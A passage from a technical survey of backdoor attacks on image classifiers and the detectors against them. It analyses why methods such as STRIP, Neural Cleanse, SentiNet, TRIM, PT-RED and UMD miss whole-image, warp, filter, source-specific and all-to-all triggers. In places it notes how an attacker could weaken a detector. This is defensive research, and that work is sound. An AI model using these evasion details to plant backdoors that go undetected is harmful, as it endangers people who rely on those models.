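Other researchers describe a lower limit. Rah, in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, puts it at 8×8 pixels, which would be 6% of a 32×32 image. Fu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed on face networks with sunglasses or lipstick as the trigger, and they blamed the triggers' size. However, they had only 130 clean images for each method and name this shortage as the main reason the competing methods did badly, so their test can't separate the effect of trigger size from that of too few images.

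Qiu and colleagues write that a semi-transparent trigger over the whole image easily defeats many defences, including Neural Cleanse, but they tested Neural Cleanse only on triggers covering 3.5% of the image, about the area of a 6×6 square. Even with these small triggers, it often failed on their deeper networks. The 19% limit on traffic signs comes from a network with eight layers, so it may be much too high for deeper ones.

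### Overlays, warps and style changes

Wang and colleagues point out that people can spot larger triggers more easily, but they expect that attackers may find less obvious large triggers. The faint Hello Kitty overlay is one example of such a trigger.

The mask norm is the trigger's area multiplied by its average opacity. A cartoon that covers all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image at an opacity of 0.15 has a norm of 154, which is larger than the norm of any clean label in the example above. At an opacity of 0.3, the norm is 307. Neural Cleanse would therefore miss the overlay unless a small part of it were enough to activate the backdoor.

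A fainter pattern can cover the whole image and still count as small. Shifting every pixel of a uniform grey image by 2 levels takes a mask value of only about 0.016 at each pixel, for a total norm of 16. Li and colleagues' success with their faint chessboard, a pattern of this kind, shows that inversion can work on a trigger that covers the whole image if the search can represent that trigger.

The patch formula cannot describe a warp, because it pastes one fixed pattern onto every picture, whereas a warp shifts the edge of a wing in one picture and the outline of a cat in another. It cannot describe a sunset style either, because the new colour of each pixel depends on what was there before. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues argue more broadly that earlier inversion methods fail to detect networks whose trigger is a style change, because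 they constrain the trigger only in pixel space, for instance by its size.

### Inversion without a limit on size

Several later methods use the network's internal features to decide what counts as a trigger.

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) starts from a candidate pattern found by another inversion method. It looks for a set of internal features that distinguishes two classes, so that swapping these features between images of the two classes also swaps their labels. It then compares this set with the features that the candidate pattern relies on. A pattern that turns cats into horses by adding ordinary horse features uses much the same set, so the method treats it as natural. A planted trigger should use different features, even if it is as large as a natural pattern. The method tests the model as a whole, and it still depends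 on the initial inversion to find the trigger.

UNICORN, a 2023 method from the team that wrote *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, widens the search itself. It transforms the image, applies a mask and pattern to the result, and then reverses the transformation:

*x*′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*)⊙φ(*x*) + *m*⊙*p*).

Here φ is a transformation that the method learns together with the mask *m* and the pattern *p*. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. Other choices of φ can represent filters, warps and style changes. UNICORN also limits how far the trigger may alter the picture's appearance and ordinary features, because such a flexible search could otherwise turn the cat into a horse. UNICORN reconstructs triggers for a model and does not test incoming images.

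Before looking for the trigger, BTI-DBF (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) finds the internal features that the network needs to classify clean images correctly. It then trains a generator to alter images so that these features stay the same while the others change as much as possible. The generator can make any kind of change to the image, and the search does not have to try each target label in turn.

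BTI-DBF also has a version that works on individual images. A second network learns to undo the generator's changes, and the defender passes every incoming image through it before classification. This repairs images without flagging them. A defender could flag an image whose label changes after the repair, but this would also wrongly flag any clean image that the repair damaged enough to change its label.

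BAN (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses backdoors whose features are hard to separate from ordinary ones. It slightly changes the network's weights to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored network, these changes tend to activate the backdoor and push clean images towards the target label, which makes the backdoor easier to find. BAN detects backdoored models and can repair them by further training, but it does not check individual images for triggers.

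These methods search for a trigger without limiting its size. To flag images, a defender would still need to combine them with an image detector such as Li and colleagues', for example by using the generator to make the detector's triggered reference images. How well the detector works would then depend on how closely the generator's changes match the attacker's trigger in their effect inside the network.

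### A full-image trigger that STRIP detects

STRIP's blending test does not require a small trigger. Gao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a Hello Kitty cartoon covering the entire image at an opacity of 0.3. The trigger worked on 99.98% of images. Triggered images had entropy scores of at most 0.0024 bits and clean images had scores of at least 0.0035 bits, so a threshold between these values would have made no errors.

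This gap is much narrower than in their other CIFAR-10 tests. The lowest clean score was only 1.5 times the highest triggered score for the cartoon, compared with 18 times for another large trigger (0.092 against 0.005) and almost four million times for a small one.

The narrow gap matters less than it may seem, because its upper end depends on a single clean image, the one whose blends the network classified most confidently. A defender who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can set a much higher threshold. In the other two CIFAR-10 tests, the thresholds at that rate were 0.28 and 0.38 bits. If the clean scores were similar in the test with the cartoon, every triggered image would have scored less than a hundredth of the threshold.

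The cartoon probably survives blending because it is the same in every triggered image. Blending the two pictures with equal weight reduces the cartoon's opacity from 0.3 to 0.15 but doesn't change its shape or position.

### Whole-image triggers that STRIP misses

Fu et al. and Guo et al. tested STRIP on several other triggers that affect the whole image. The table gives STRIP's AUROC beside that of each team's own method, which is the five-metric detector for Fu et al. and SCALE-UP with clean reference images for Guo et al.

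| Trigger | Images | STRIP | Team's own method | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended overlay | Digits | 0.910 | 0.974 | Fu and colleagues |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 200-class ImageNet subset | 0.875 | 0.984 | Fu and colleagues |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | CIFAR-10 | 0.498 | 0.945 | Guo and colleagues |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | Tiny ImageNet | 0.471 | 0.949 | Guo and colleagues |
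| Adversarial pattern, same for all images | CIFAR-10 | 0.671 | 0.830 | Guo and colleagues |
| Warp | CIFAR-10 | 0.510 | 0.924 | Fu and colleagues |
| Warp | CIFAR-10 | 0.475 | 0.925 | Guo and colleagues |
| Warp | Traffic signs | 0.424 | 0.992 | Fu and colleagues |
| Photo filter | Traffic signs | 0.402 | 0.930 | Fu and colleagues |

All of these triggers can affect the whole picture, yet STRIP's scores range from 0.910 to worse than chance, so area cannot explain its failures. Fu and colleagues suggest that blending breaks many triggers, which fits most of the table. A fixed overlay keeps its shape in a blend, but a warped picture blended with an ordinary one has two sets of edges, and only one follows the attacker's warp. The attacker has also trained the network to ignore other, random warps, so the network may well treat the mixture as unwarped. Blending a filtered picture with an unfiltered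 one gives colours that match neither.

Whether a trigger survives can also depend on the experiment. The invisible pattern in the table comes each time from the same published attack, in which a separate network generates a pattern for each image and hides it in the pixels. STRIP detected it fairly well in Fu and colleagues' test but did no better than chance when Guo and colleagues tested it with different images and separately trained networks. For warps on CIFAR-10, however, the two teams' results are very close.

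An AUROC of 0.402 means that STRIP ranked the clean image as more suspicious than the triggered one in about 60% of pairs. This would be expected if blending stopped the filter from activating the backdoor, because the network would then have to recognise a traffic sign with distorted colours in a mixture of two pictures. It would probably be less certain than for an ordinary sign, and STRIP treats uncertainty as evidence that the image is clean.

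### Disturbances that leave the trigger working

SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values instead of blending pictures, and it did much better on the same triggers. The averages for the two kinds of attack that Guo and colleagues tested show the contrast. The three patch attacks use an ordinary patch, a patch that the attacker adds only to training images already in the target class, and a patch whose position and appearance can vary. The other three attacks use the adversarial pattern, the warp and the invisible pattern from the table above.

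| Images and detector | Average AUROC, three patches | Average AUROC, three whole-image triggers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STRIP | 0.967 | 0.548 |
| CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP | 0.965 | 0.900 |
| Tiny ImageNet, STRIP | 0.952 | 0.537 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SCALE-UP | 0.932 | 0.886 |

Brightening probably leaves a warp in place because it changes pixel values without moving edges. The warp disappears only where so many pixels reach the maximum value that the edges vanish. This saturation may also explain why SCALE-UP did worst on the adversarial pattern, which would vanish from the brighter parts of the picture.

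Patch size made little difference to SCALE-UP. When Guo and colleagues varied it for two patch attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC stayed above 0.93. Network design mattered more for some triggers. Using a VGG-19 network lowered the AUROC for the invisible pattern on Tiny ImageNet from 0.949 to 0.836, and from 0.948 to 0.767 for the version of SCALE-UP that uses no clean images.

#### Noise points in the opposite direction

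When Guo and colleagues replaced brightening with random noise, their method stopped working on warps and invisible patterns. On CIFAR-10, the version that uses clean images had AUROCs of 0.432 and 0.444. Guo and colleagues suggest that such triggers are less robust because they are invisible and spread over the whole image.

Fu and colleagues designed their noise metric to exploit the same fragility. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.508 to 0.924 for the warp on CIFAR-10, from 0.746 to 0.992 for the warp on traffic signs, and from 0.835 to 0.984 for the invisible pattern.

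The two results are compatible. Guo and colleagues' version treats a stable label as suspicious, so it ranks a fragile trigger as clean. Reversing the score would help little, raising the AUROC only from 0.432 to 0.568. Fu and colleagues' detector keeps the results for the 16 noise levels separate, so it can reveal a difference that an average would hide.

How the networks were trained may also have contributed. Guo and colleagues had noticed that the warp and the invisible pattern can make a backdoored CIFAR-10 network unusually sensitive to noisy images, so for the noise test they trained the backdoored networks to respond to noise as clean networks do. An attacker could do the same to weaken Fu and colleagues' noise metric, although Fu and colleagues found no straightforward way to build an attack that defeats all five metrics.

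The warp on CIFAR-10 was already the hardest case for the detector. With a threshold based on clean images, it flagged 87.1% of the warped images and 11.2% of the clean ones. It did better on the filtered traffic signs, flagging 90.2% of triggered images and 4.9% of clean ones. The filter worked on only 90.2% of images, and the detector missed only images on which the filter had failed.

### When the test depends on regions

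Gao and colleagues list both SentiNet and Neural Cleanse as methods that large triggers reportedly evade. If the trigger covers the whole picture, SentiNet may paste a region so large that it hides most of each clean image. Its scores would then resemble those in the earlier example of a cat that fills the frame. If SentiNet cuts out a smaller region, that region may contain too little of the trigger to activate the backdoor. This may be why SentiNet missed nearly all the full-image blends and warps in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier.

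Some regional tests can still detect whole-image triggers. Three of Fu and colleagues' four rectangle-based metrics were enough for an AUROC above 0.9 on 12 of their 15 triggers, including the photo filter and the blended overlay on digits. The exceptions were the two warps and the invisible pattern. A test that copies regions needs part of the trigger to work alone. A rectangle cut from a filtered picture keeps the filter's colours, which may be enough to influence the label, while the warps and the invisible pattern may need more of the image to work.

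The problem is harder for a test that removes regions, because it has to remove enough of the trigger to disable it without also removing the object. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present TRIM, which removes one region at a time, as a defence for triggers "beyond small patches". They tested it on CIFAR-10 with triggers of 3×3 and 7×7 pixels.

| Attack | Success after repair, 3×3 | Success after repair, 7×7 |
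|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Physical-style patch | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Patch with correct training labels | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The larger patches were easier to remove, perhaps because the segmentation model could outline them more reliably. But a 7×7 patch covers only 4.8% of a 32×32 image, so this test is weak evidence about large triggers. TRIM skips regions that cover more than 25% of the image, so it would skip a white square of 17×17 pixels (28%) if the segmentation model outlined it as one region. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test patches near this limit.

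In the 7×7 test with the BadNets patch, the network labelled 82.3% of clean images correctly without TRIM and 87.2% with it. This improvement of about 5 percentage points is hard to explain, because a clean image has no trigger to repair and TRIM can only remove content from it.

TRIM's results for a "blended" attack are not good evidence that it can detect or remove a full-image overlay like Hello Kitty. After repair, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6.1% on CIFAR-10 and from almost 100% to 6.1% on ImageNet-10. This would be surprising if the overlay had covered the whole picture, because removing one region leaves the overlay everywhere else. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy include the attack among their results for 3×3-pixel triggers and give neither the overlay's opacity nor its area, so they may have used a small, semi-transparent patch. The 7×7 test does not include the blended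 attack.

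## What goes wrong when the target label depends on the source class?

An all-to-all attack can defeat a detector even when the trigger is tiny. Many of the detectors described so far look for a label that doesn't depend on the picture outside the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 example, the white 3×3 square now makes the network label a cat "deer", a dog "frog" and a truck "airplane". The network has to recognise the cat as well as the square, so its label depends on the rest of the picture much as it does for a clean image.

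### Why STRIP's score stays the same

STRIP blends the incoming image with clean pictures and measures the entropy of the network's output for each blend. In the earlier example with three classes, a blend of a clean image gave the output (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If the same image carries an all-to-all trigger that moves each class's probability to the next class, and the last class's to the first, the output becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Its entropy is 0.25×2 + 0.5×1 + 0.25×2, which is also 1.5 bits.

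The same holds for any number of classes. If the trigger reorders the probabilities *y*ᵢ according to a permutation π, the entropy is

−Σ *y*_π(*i*) log₂ *y*_π(*i*) = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ,

because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Every blend of the triggered image has the same entropy as the matching blend of the clean image, so no threshold can separate the two. A threshold that rejects 1% of clean images would catch 1% of triggered ones.

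This argument depends on the trigger surviving blending and on the network shifting all the probabilities, not only the highest one. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, because they learn the trigger from single images rather than blends. If blending weakened the trigger so that the output fell halfway between the shifted and unshifted versions, the example would give (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), with an entropy of 1.56 bits. Averaging an output with a reordered copy of itself never lowers the entropy, so this weakening would make the image look slightly cleaner to STRIP.

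An experiment by Fu and colleagues gave a result close to this prediction. They trained a network on handwritten digits with a trigger that made it label each digit as the next one, and the trigger worked on 95.2% of images. STRIP's AUROC was 0.457, slightly worse than chance, while their own five-metric detector scored 0.938.

Fu and colleagues attribute STRIP's failure to blending, which they say can stop a trigger from working. That would also give an AUROC near 0.5, so the AUROC alone doesn't show which explanation is right. But in the same experiments, STRIP's AUROC was above 0.93 for the two-pixel and four-pixel triggers, which also altered digits but always led to the label 0. So blending doesn't destroy every small trigger on digits, and the permutation argument implies that STRIP would fail even when the trigger survives.

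### Source-specific attacks and the number of source classes

STRIP works on all-to-one attacks because the trigger moves every class's probability to a single label. A source-specific attack does this only for the source classes. Suppose that for a blend without a trigger, the network is 50% confident in "cat", 25% in "dog" and 25% in "ship". Under the same idealised assumptions, adding the square would change the output as follows.

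| Attack | Output for the blend | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 50% cat, 25% dog, 25% ship | 1.5 bits |
| All-to-one, target "horse" | 100% horse | 0 bits |
| Source-specific, sources 0–6, target "horse" | 75% horse, 25% ship | 0.81 bits |
| Source-specific, cats only, target "horse" | 50% horse, 25% dog, 25% ship | 1.5 bits |
| All-to-all | 50% deer, 25% frog, 25% truck | 1.5 bits |

An attack with fewer source classes lowers the entropy less. With one source class, the entropy falls only if the blend also contains something that looks like the target class.

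Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on the source-specific attack described earlier, whose trigger worked on 98.2% of images from its seven source classes. This was a fairly favourable case for STRIP, because the trigger sent images from most of the classes to one label. Entropy scores differed visibly between 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered ones from the source classes, and they suggest that inputs with extremely low entropy are more likely to carry the trigger.

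They nevertheless conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against such attacks unless the defender has images known to be triggered to examine, and they leave the problem to future work. They give no detection rates for this test. The defender can set STRIP's usual threshold using only clean images, so STRIP would probably catch the triggered images with the lowest scores, but the published results don't show how many.

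To limit a trigger to chosen source classes, the attacker must also add it to training images from the other classes and label those images correctly. Gao and colleagues note that without this step, the trigger would work on every class. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) call this effect "collateral damage". They observed it in CIFAR-10 networks whose attacker had poisoned only automobile images, with "truck" as the target. Many of these networks also misclassified a large share of images from other classes as "truck" when the trigger was present. This should make a careless source-specific attack easier for STRIP to detect, because the trigger works on more classes than the attacker intended.

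#### Many targets are not the problem in themselves

STRIP did very well in the earlier test in which Gao and colleagues put ten triggers with ten different targets into one CIFAR-10 network. The network had as many target labels as in an all-to-all attack, but each trigger led to one label whatever the picture showed. The network classified a blend containing the "airplane" trigger as an airplane whether the other picture was a cat or a truck, so the entropy was close to zero. Success against many triggers with fixed labels is therefore no evidence that a detector can handle a single trigger whose label depends on the source class.

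Fu and colleagues put three triggers (sunglasses, lipstick and eyebrows) into a face-recognition network, and STRIP failed to detect some of them. Each trigger had a fixed target, so the permutation argument doesn't apply here. Fu and colleagues' explanation that blending damages triggers is more plausible.

### Do brightening, corruption and amplification avoid the problem?

SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC don't measure entropy, but a similar argument applies to SCALE-UP and TeCo, and the reason for expecting IBD-PSC to work no longer holds. The examples below are predictions based on how each method works, not measured results.

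SCALE-UP makes five brighter copies of the image and scores it by the fraction that keep the original label. Suppose the network labels a clean image "cat" and its copies "cat", "cat", "dog", "frog" and "frog". The score is 0.4. If the same image carries an all-to-all trigger that survives brightening, the network labels it "deer" and its copies "deer", "deer", "frog", "horse" and "horse", so the score is still 0.4. If brightening destroys the trigger in some copies, they lose the label "deer" sooner, and the triggered image looks cleaner than the clean one because its score is lower.

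TeCo is more likely to detect these triggers because it measures how unevenly an image's predicted label holds up across types of corruption. In the earlier example, the label of a clean image changed at severity levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, giving a score of 0.49, while a triggered image scored 2.45.

With an all-to-all trigger, the label changes as soon as the corruption hides either the trigger or the cat. If two types of corruption destroy the trigger at level 1, the label changes at levels 1, 1, 4, 3 and 4. The score is then 1.36, still above the suggested threshold of 1 but much lower than 2.45. If the trigger lasts at least as long as the cat under every type of corruption, the score is 0.49 and TeCo cannot distinguish the image from a clean one.

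Hou and colleagues' explanation of why amplification works in IBD-PSC depends on the target class having the widest feature distribution, but in an all-to-all attack every class is a target. If the attacker poisons all classes equally, there is no obvious reason for one class's distribution to be much wider than the rest, or for a cat image with the trigger to keep the label "deer" longer under amplification than a real deer image does. The permutation argument is less exact here, because amplification changes the network itself and could affect the trigger's features differently from the cat's. IBD-PSC might still detect some all-to-all attacks, but this explanation gives no reason to expect it.

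### Separating the trigger from the object

SentiNet pastes the suspicious region onto 100 clean images and counts how many take the incoming image's label. With an all-to-one trigger, nearly all of them do. Suppose instead that an all-to-all trigger makes the network label an incoming cat "deer". When SentiNet pastes the trigger onto the clean images, only the ten cats among them become "deer". Automobiles become "bird", and deer become "dog". The count is about 10, the same as for a region with no effect, even though the trigger has changed nearly every label.

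Fu and colleagues' detector avoids this problem by swapping central rectangles in both directions and recording several kinds of change. The table adds an all-to-all trigger to the earlier idealised example, in which the rectangle contains the whole cat but not the square in the corner.

| Metric | Clean cat, "cat" | All-to-one, "horse" | All-to-all, "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
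| Weakness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensitivity | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Inverse sensitivity | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Sensitivity is the share of clean images whose centres can cover the triggered cat without changing the predicted label. It exposes an all-to-one trigger but not an all-to-all one, because the all-to-all label depends on the animal or vehicle in the centre. Robustness and inverse sensitivity still differ from their clean values. For instance, when the cat's centre covers a clean truck, the result is a cat without a square, which the network labels "cat", not "deer". When a truck's centre covers the triggered cat, the result is a truck with a square, which the network labels "airplane".

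The experiment on digits fits this explanation. Fu and colleagues found that clean and triggered images had similar robustness and inverse sensitivity when the rectangles were small, but distinguishable values when the rectangles were large. Small rectangles leave most of the digit in place, so they don't separate the digit from the trigger.

The detector's main weakness in this test was false alarms. With a threshold set on clean images, it flagged every triggered image but also 7.6% of clean ones. Rejecting the flagged images reduced the share of clean images that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 97.2% to 90.7%. Every warp, filter and invisible pattern in the experiments had one fixed target label, so the good result on digits may not extend to an all-to-all warp, which no rectangle can separate from the object.

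### Two reasons Neural Cleanse fails

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends images of all other classes to one label. In an all-to-all attack, there may be no such pattern. The white square makes the network label cats as "deer", but cats are only one of the nine classes that the search for "deer" must convert. The square therefore works on about 11% of the images, far below Neural Cleanse's 99% target. The search has to add ordinary deer features to convert the rest, and the mask becomes as large as it would be in a clean network.

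A source-specific trigger comes closer to converting images from every class. Gao and colleagues' trigger worked on about 80% of images from the nine classes other than "horse", including ships and trucks. The inversion search would still have to enlarge the pattern until it also converted the remaining ships and trucks.

If the defender relaxed the search to accept a pattern that worked on only one class, the search could find the square for every label, with a mask norm of about 9 each time. But Neural Cleanse flags a label only if its mask is much smaller than the median, and the median would also be about 9, so it would flag none of them. This is also why Neural Cleanse struggled with separate triggers for many labels. Gao and colleagues cite results on a face-recognition dataset in which it could handle attacks on at most 36.9% of the labels.

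In 2020, Xiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on attacks with one source class and with nine. They trained 25 CIFAR-10 networks for each attack and counted a success when Neural Cleanse flagged the right target label. With a faint chessboard trigger, it succeeded on all 25 networks when there were nine source classes, but on only 16% when automobiles were the only source class. With a trigger that altered four pixels and automobiles as the only source class, it succeeded on 36%. It also flagged 16% of clean networks, so a warning was weak evidence of a backdoor. These triggers are very different from the patches Neural Cleanse was designed for, but the nine-class result shows that it could detect the chessboard when the attack covered every class except the target.

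### Searching each pair of classes

The 2020 method, later known as PT-RED, searches separately for every pair of source class *s* and target class *t*. It looks for the smallest change *v* that, when added to clean images of class *s*, makes the network label at least 80% of them *t*:

minimise ‖*v*‖ subject to (1/|*D*ₛ|) Σ *ₓ* **1**{*f*(*x* + *v*) = *t*} ≥ 0.8.

The sum runs over *D*ₛ, the set of clean images of class *s*. The method starts with no change and adjusts *v* step by step until *v* converts enough images, keeping pixel values within their normal range. The white square meets the condition for the pair cat and deer even if it never turns a dog into a deer.

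A network with *K* classes has *K*(*K* − 1) such pairs, so CIFAR-10 requires 90 searches instead of 10, and the 43 traffic-sign classes require 1,806. The face network with 1,283 labels would need more than 1.6 million.

The pair-wise search adds less computation than you would expect from these numbers, because each search uses images from only one class. With *N* clean images per class and *T* steps per search, Xiang and colleagues calculate that both methods need 2*NTK*(*K* − 1) backward passes, which compute how each pixel should change. On their four-pixel attack, the pair-wise search took an average of 698 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 912, because converting nine classes at once needed more steps. The calculation is based on Neural Cleanse using all *N* images from every class. On a network with many labels, it could use a smaller sample, but the pair-wise search always needs some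 images from each class.

#### Deciding which pairs are suspicious

PT-RED takes the reciprocal of each size, so unusually small patterns give large values. It then fits a Gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, to the values it assumes are ordinary. Finally, it uses this curve to calculate the probability that the largest of all *K*(*K* − 1) values would be at least as large as the one observed, and flags the network if that probability is below 5%.

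This last step accounts for the number of searches. Suppose any one clean pair has a 0.1% chance of producing a value at least as large as the one observed. With 90 independent clean pairs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%, so the method would not raise an alarm.

On the single-source attacks, PT-RED found the backdoor and the correct pair in 92% of networks for both the chessboard and the four-pixel trigger. It flagged none of the 25 clean networks. When it named the wrong source class, the trigger also converted that class at a high rate through collateral damage.

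However, PT-RED assumes that an attack has only one target label. On CIFAR-10, such an attack can involve at most nine pairs, so PT-RED leaves out the nine largest values when it fits the curve. An all-to-all attack involves ten pairs, so at least one attacked pair remains among the values treated as normal. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 values, attacked pairs included, the detection rate on their three attacks fell to between 44% and 52%.

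Searching by pairs of classes also finds more small patterns that change the label without a backdoor. Even a clean network may classify automobiles as trucks after a small change, because the two classes look alike. A defender who relies on pattern size alone will therefore get many false alarms.

### Testing whether a pattern works for other pairs

UMD (Xiang et al., 2023) relies on an all-to-all attack having only one trigger. The pattern that makes the model classify cats as deer should therefore also make it classify dogs as frogs and trucks as airplanes. A natural pattern that makes the model classify automobiles as trucks would not be expected to cause these other errors.

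The method first searches for a pattern for each pair of source and target classes. It then measures how well each pattern transfers to every other pair. To compute the transferability from pair *a* to pair *b*, it adds the pattern found for *a* to clean images from *b*'s source class and measures the share that the network gives *b*'s target label. If the cat-to-deer pattern makes the network label 18 of 20 dog images "frog", the transferability from cat-to-deer to dog-to-frog is 0.9.

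UMD next looks for a group of pairs whose patterns transfer well within the group but poorly to pairs outside it. Each source class may appear only once, since one trigger can't send the same class to two labels. The method adds pairs one at a time and keeps the group that best balances the two transfer conditions.

Some group always comes out best, even in a clean network, so UMD also checks whether the group's patterns are unusually small. It uses the same median-based index as Neural Cleanse, but applies it to the reciprocals of the pattern sizes and calculates the normal median and spread only from pairs outside the group. Leaving the group out keeps the attacked pairs from making one another look normal. The threshold rises with the number of pairs outside the group. For an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, there are 80 such pairs and the threshold is about 3.2, compared with the fixed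 value of 2 in Neural Cleanse. For 43 classes of traffic sign, it is about 4.0.

#### How UMD compares on all-to-all attacks

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on ten clean networks for each dataset and up to 20 backdoored networks for each attack. Usually, half of the backdoored networks had a patch trigger and the other half a faint X across the image. The all-to-all attacks assigned target labels at random, with each class the target of exactly one other. The table shows the share of networks each method flagged. The larger images came from ten ImageNet classes.

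| Images and method | Clean networks | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, PT-RED | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, UMD | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Traffic signs, Neural Cleanse | 10% | 85% | 35% |
| Traffic signs, PT-RED | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Traffic signs, UMD | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset, Neural Cleanse | 10% | 85% | 15% |
| ImageNet subset, PT-RED | 20% | 60% | 0% |
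| ImageNet subset, UMD | 20% | 90% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged a smaller share of all-to-all networks than of clean ones, so a warning was not evidence of an all-to-all attack. PT-RED had the same problem on traffic signs. It wrongly flagged clean networks much more often than in its original tests, perhaps because it had only 10 clean images per class instead of 100. It was also designed to detect faint additive changes, not the patches used as triggers in half of these networks.

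UMD's advantage on all-to-all attacks is large, but the false alarm rates, which had a target of 5%, are rough estimates because each comes from only ten networks. Testing transferability clearly helped control false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues removed this test and looked only for unusually small patterns, the method flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks.

All-to-all attacks were also harder to plant on larger images. On the ImageNet subset, the patch attacks mostly failed, so the last column there covers only the faint X, which worked on an average of 82% of images.

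UMD also detected nine of ten all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 that used a blended overlay as the trigger, by searching for a common change to the network's internal features instead of to the pixels. It detected eight of ten attacks with only one source class, even though these offer no second pair to compare. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to collateral damage, which creates extra pairs that the attacker did not intend. A more precise attacker could avoid creating them.

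### What is still missing for individual images

UMD detects backdoored networks, not triggered images. It also lists the attacked pairs and provides a pattern for each, which a defender could use to build an image detector. But the list may be incomplete. In the all-to-all networks it flagged, UMD found 98% of the attacked pairs on CIFAR-10, 86% on traffic signs and 65% on the ImageNet subset. At 86%, the defender would have no pattern for about 6 of the 43 traffic signs.

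If every label is a target, the defender also has to check every image, not only those labelled "horse". A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the clean images it checks would flag 1% of all clean traffic, compared with about 0.1% in an all-to-one attack.

Li and colleagues' 2021 detector, which compares an image's features with those of each class, could be adapted to this setting. For an image labelled "deer", it would compare the image's features with those of real deer and those of cats carrying the reconstructed pattern. CIFAR-10 would need 20 feature distributions, because each of its ten classes would need one for clean images and one for triggered images.

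The simpler test of adding the reconstructed pattern and comparing outputs might work better for an all-to-all attack than for an all-to-one attack. In the all-to-one case, it can't easily separate real horses from triggered cats. In an all-to-all attack, adding the pattern to a real deer should change its label to "dog", while a triggered cat should keep its label, "deer", provided that the network treats two copies of the trigger as one. An unchanged label would then be suspicious for every class. This is only a prediction, and it depends on an accurate reconstruction.

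In 2020, Xiang and colleagues suggested another approach, measuring how strongly each incoming image correlates with the reconstructed pattern, but left it for future work. Their reconstructions show why this might work for some triggers but not others. For the chessboard trigger, the search recovered a similar chessboard. For one of the four-pixel triggers, it mainly changed the area around a single pixel, so the correlation would miss most of the attacker's pattern.

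### Looking for a label that changes

TRIM removes one region of the image at a time and checks whether the network's label changes, so it doesn't require a fixed target. If the network labels a triggered cat "deer" and removing the square restores "cat", the change is suspicious, as it would be with any other wrong label. In a source-specific attack, the network may still label a triggered ship correctly. Removing the trigger then doesn't change the label, but the trigger does no harm in that image either.

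Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The figures are averages over a BadNets patch, a blended trigger and a physical-style patch.

| Images and attack | Success without TRIM | Success after repair | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 99.05% | 4.71% | 86.53% |
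| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 88.07% | 4.56% | 84.86% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 87.63% | 4.04% | 80.03% |
| ImageNet-10, all-to-one | 94.21% | 5.76% | 78.06% |
| ImageNet-10, all-to-all | 51.78% | 6.90% | 72.29% |

On CIFAR-10, TRIM left about 5% of the original attack success in all three cases, so it worked about equally well whether or not the target was fixed. On ImageNet-10, the all-to-all attack was much weaker to begin with, and TRIM left about 13% of its original success, compared with 6% for the all-to-one attack.

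The untargeted result is hard to reconcile with the clean accuracy. If any wrong label counts as a success, a 4.04% success rate means the network correctly labelled about 96% of the repaired triggered images, yet it correctly labelled only 80% of clean images after the same process. The figures could be consistent if the test counted only triggered images that the network would have labelled correctly without the trigger, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy define success as any incorrect prediction.

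These figures again measure repair rather than detection. An all-to-all attack also makes it harder to tell which region is the trigger. In an all-to-one attack, removing a small airplane leaves the label "horse" unchanged while the square trigger remains, so TRIM flags only the square. In an all-to-all attack, removing either the airplane or the square can change the label. TRIM may then remove both, which stops the attack but also removes the object the network needs to classify.

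## Does reading the network's internal activity avoid these failures?

An all-to-all trigger makes the network label a cat "deer", which requires the network to recognise the cat. Its inner layers should therefore respond much as they do to other cats, at least until late in the computation. A warped or tinted cat labelled "horse" should produce similar activity, because it still has a cat's outline. A defender who can read the inner layers can look for this mismatch between the label and the activity that led to it. Two detectors described earlier, density models built on an inverted trigger and IBD-PSC, already use internal activity. However, the density models need the inversion to succeed, and the explanation for IBD-PSC assumes a single target class.

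### Following an image's neighbours from layer to layer

*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TED, which compares the incoming image with clean reference images at every layer. The defender takes *m* clean images from each class and records their activations at each layer. At each layer, TED ranks all the clean images by how close their activations are to those of the incoming image, then records the rank of the closest one from the class the network predicted. The list of these ranks, *K*₁ to *K*ₙ for a network with *n* layers, describes the image's path through the network.

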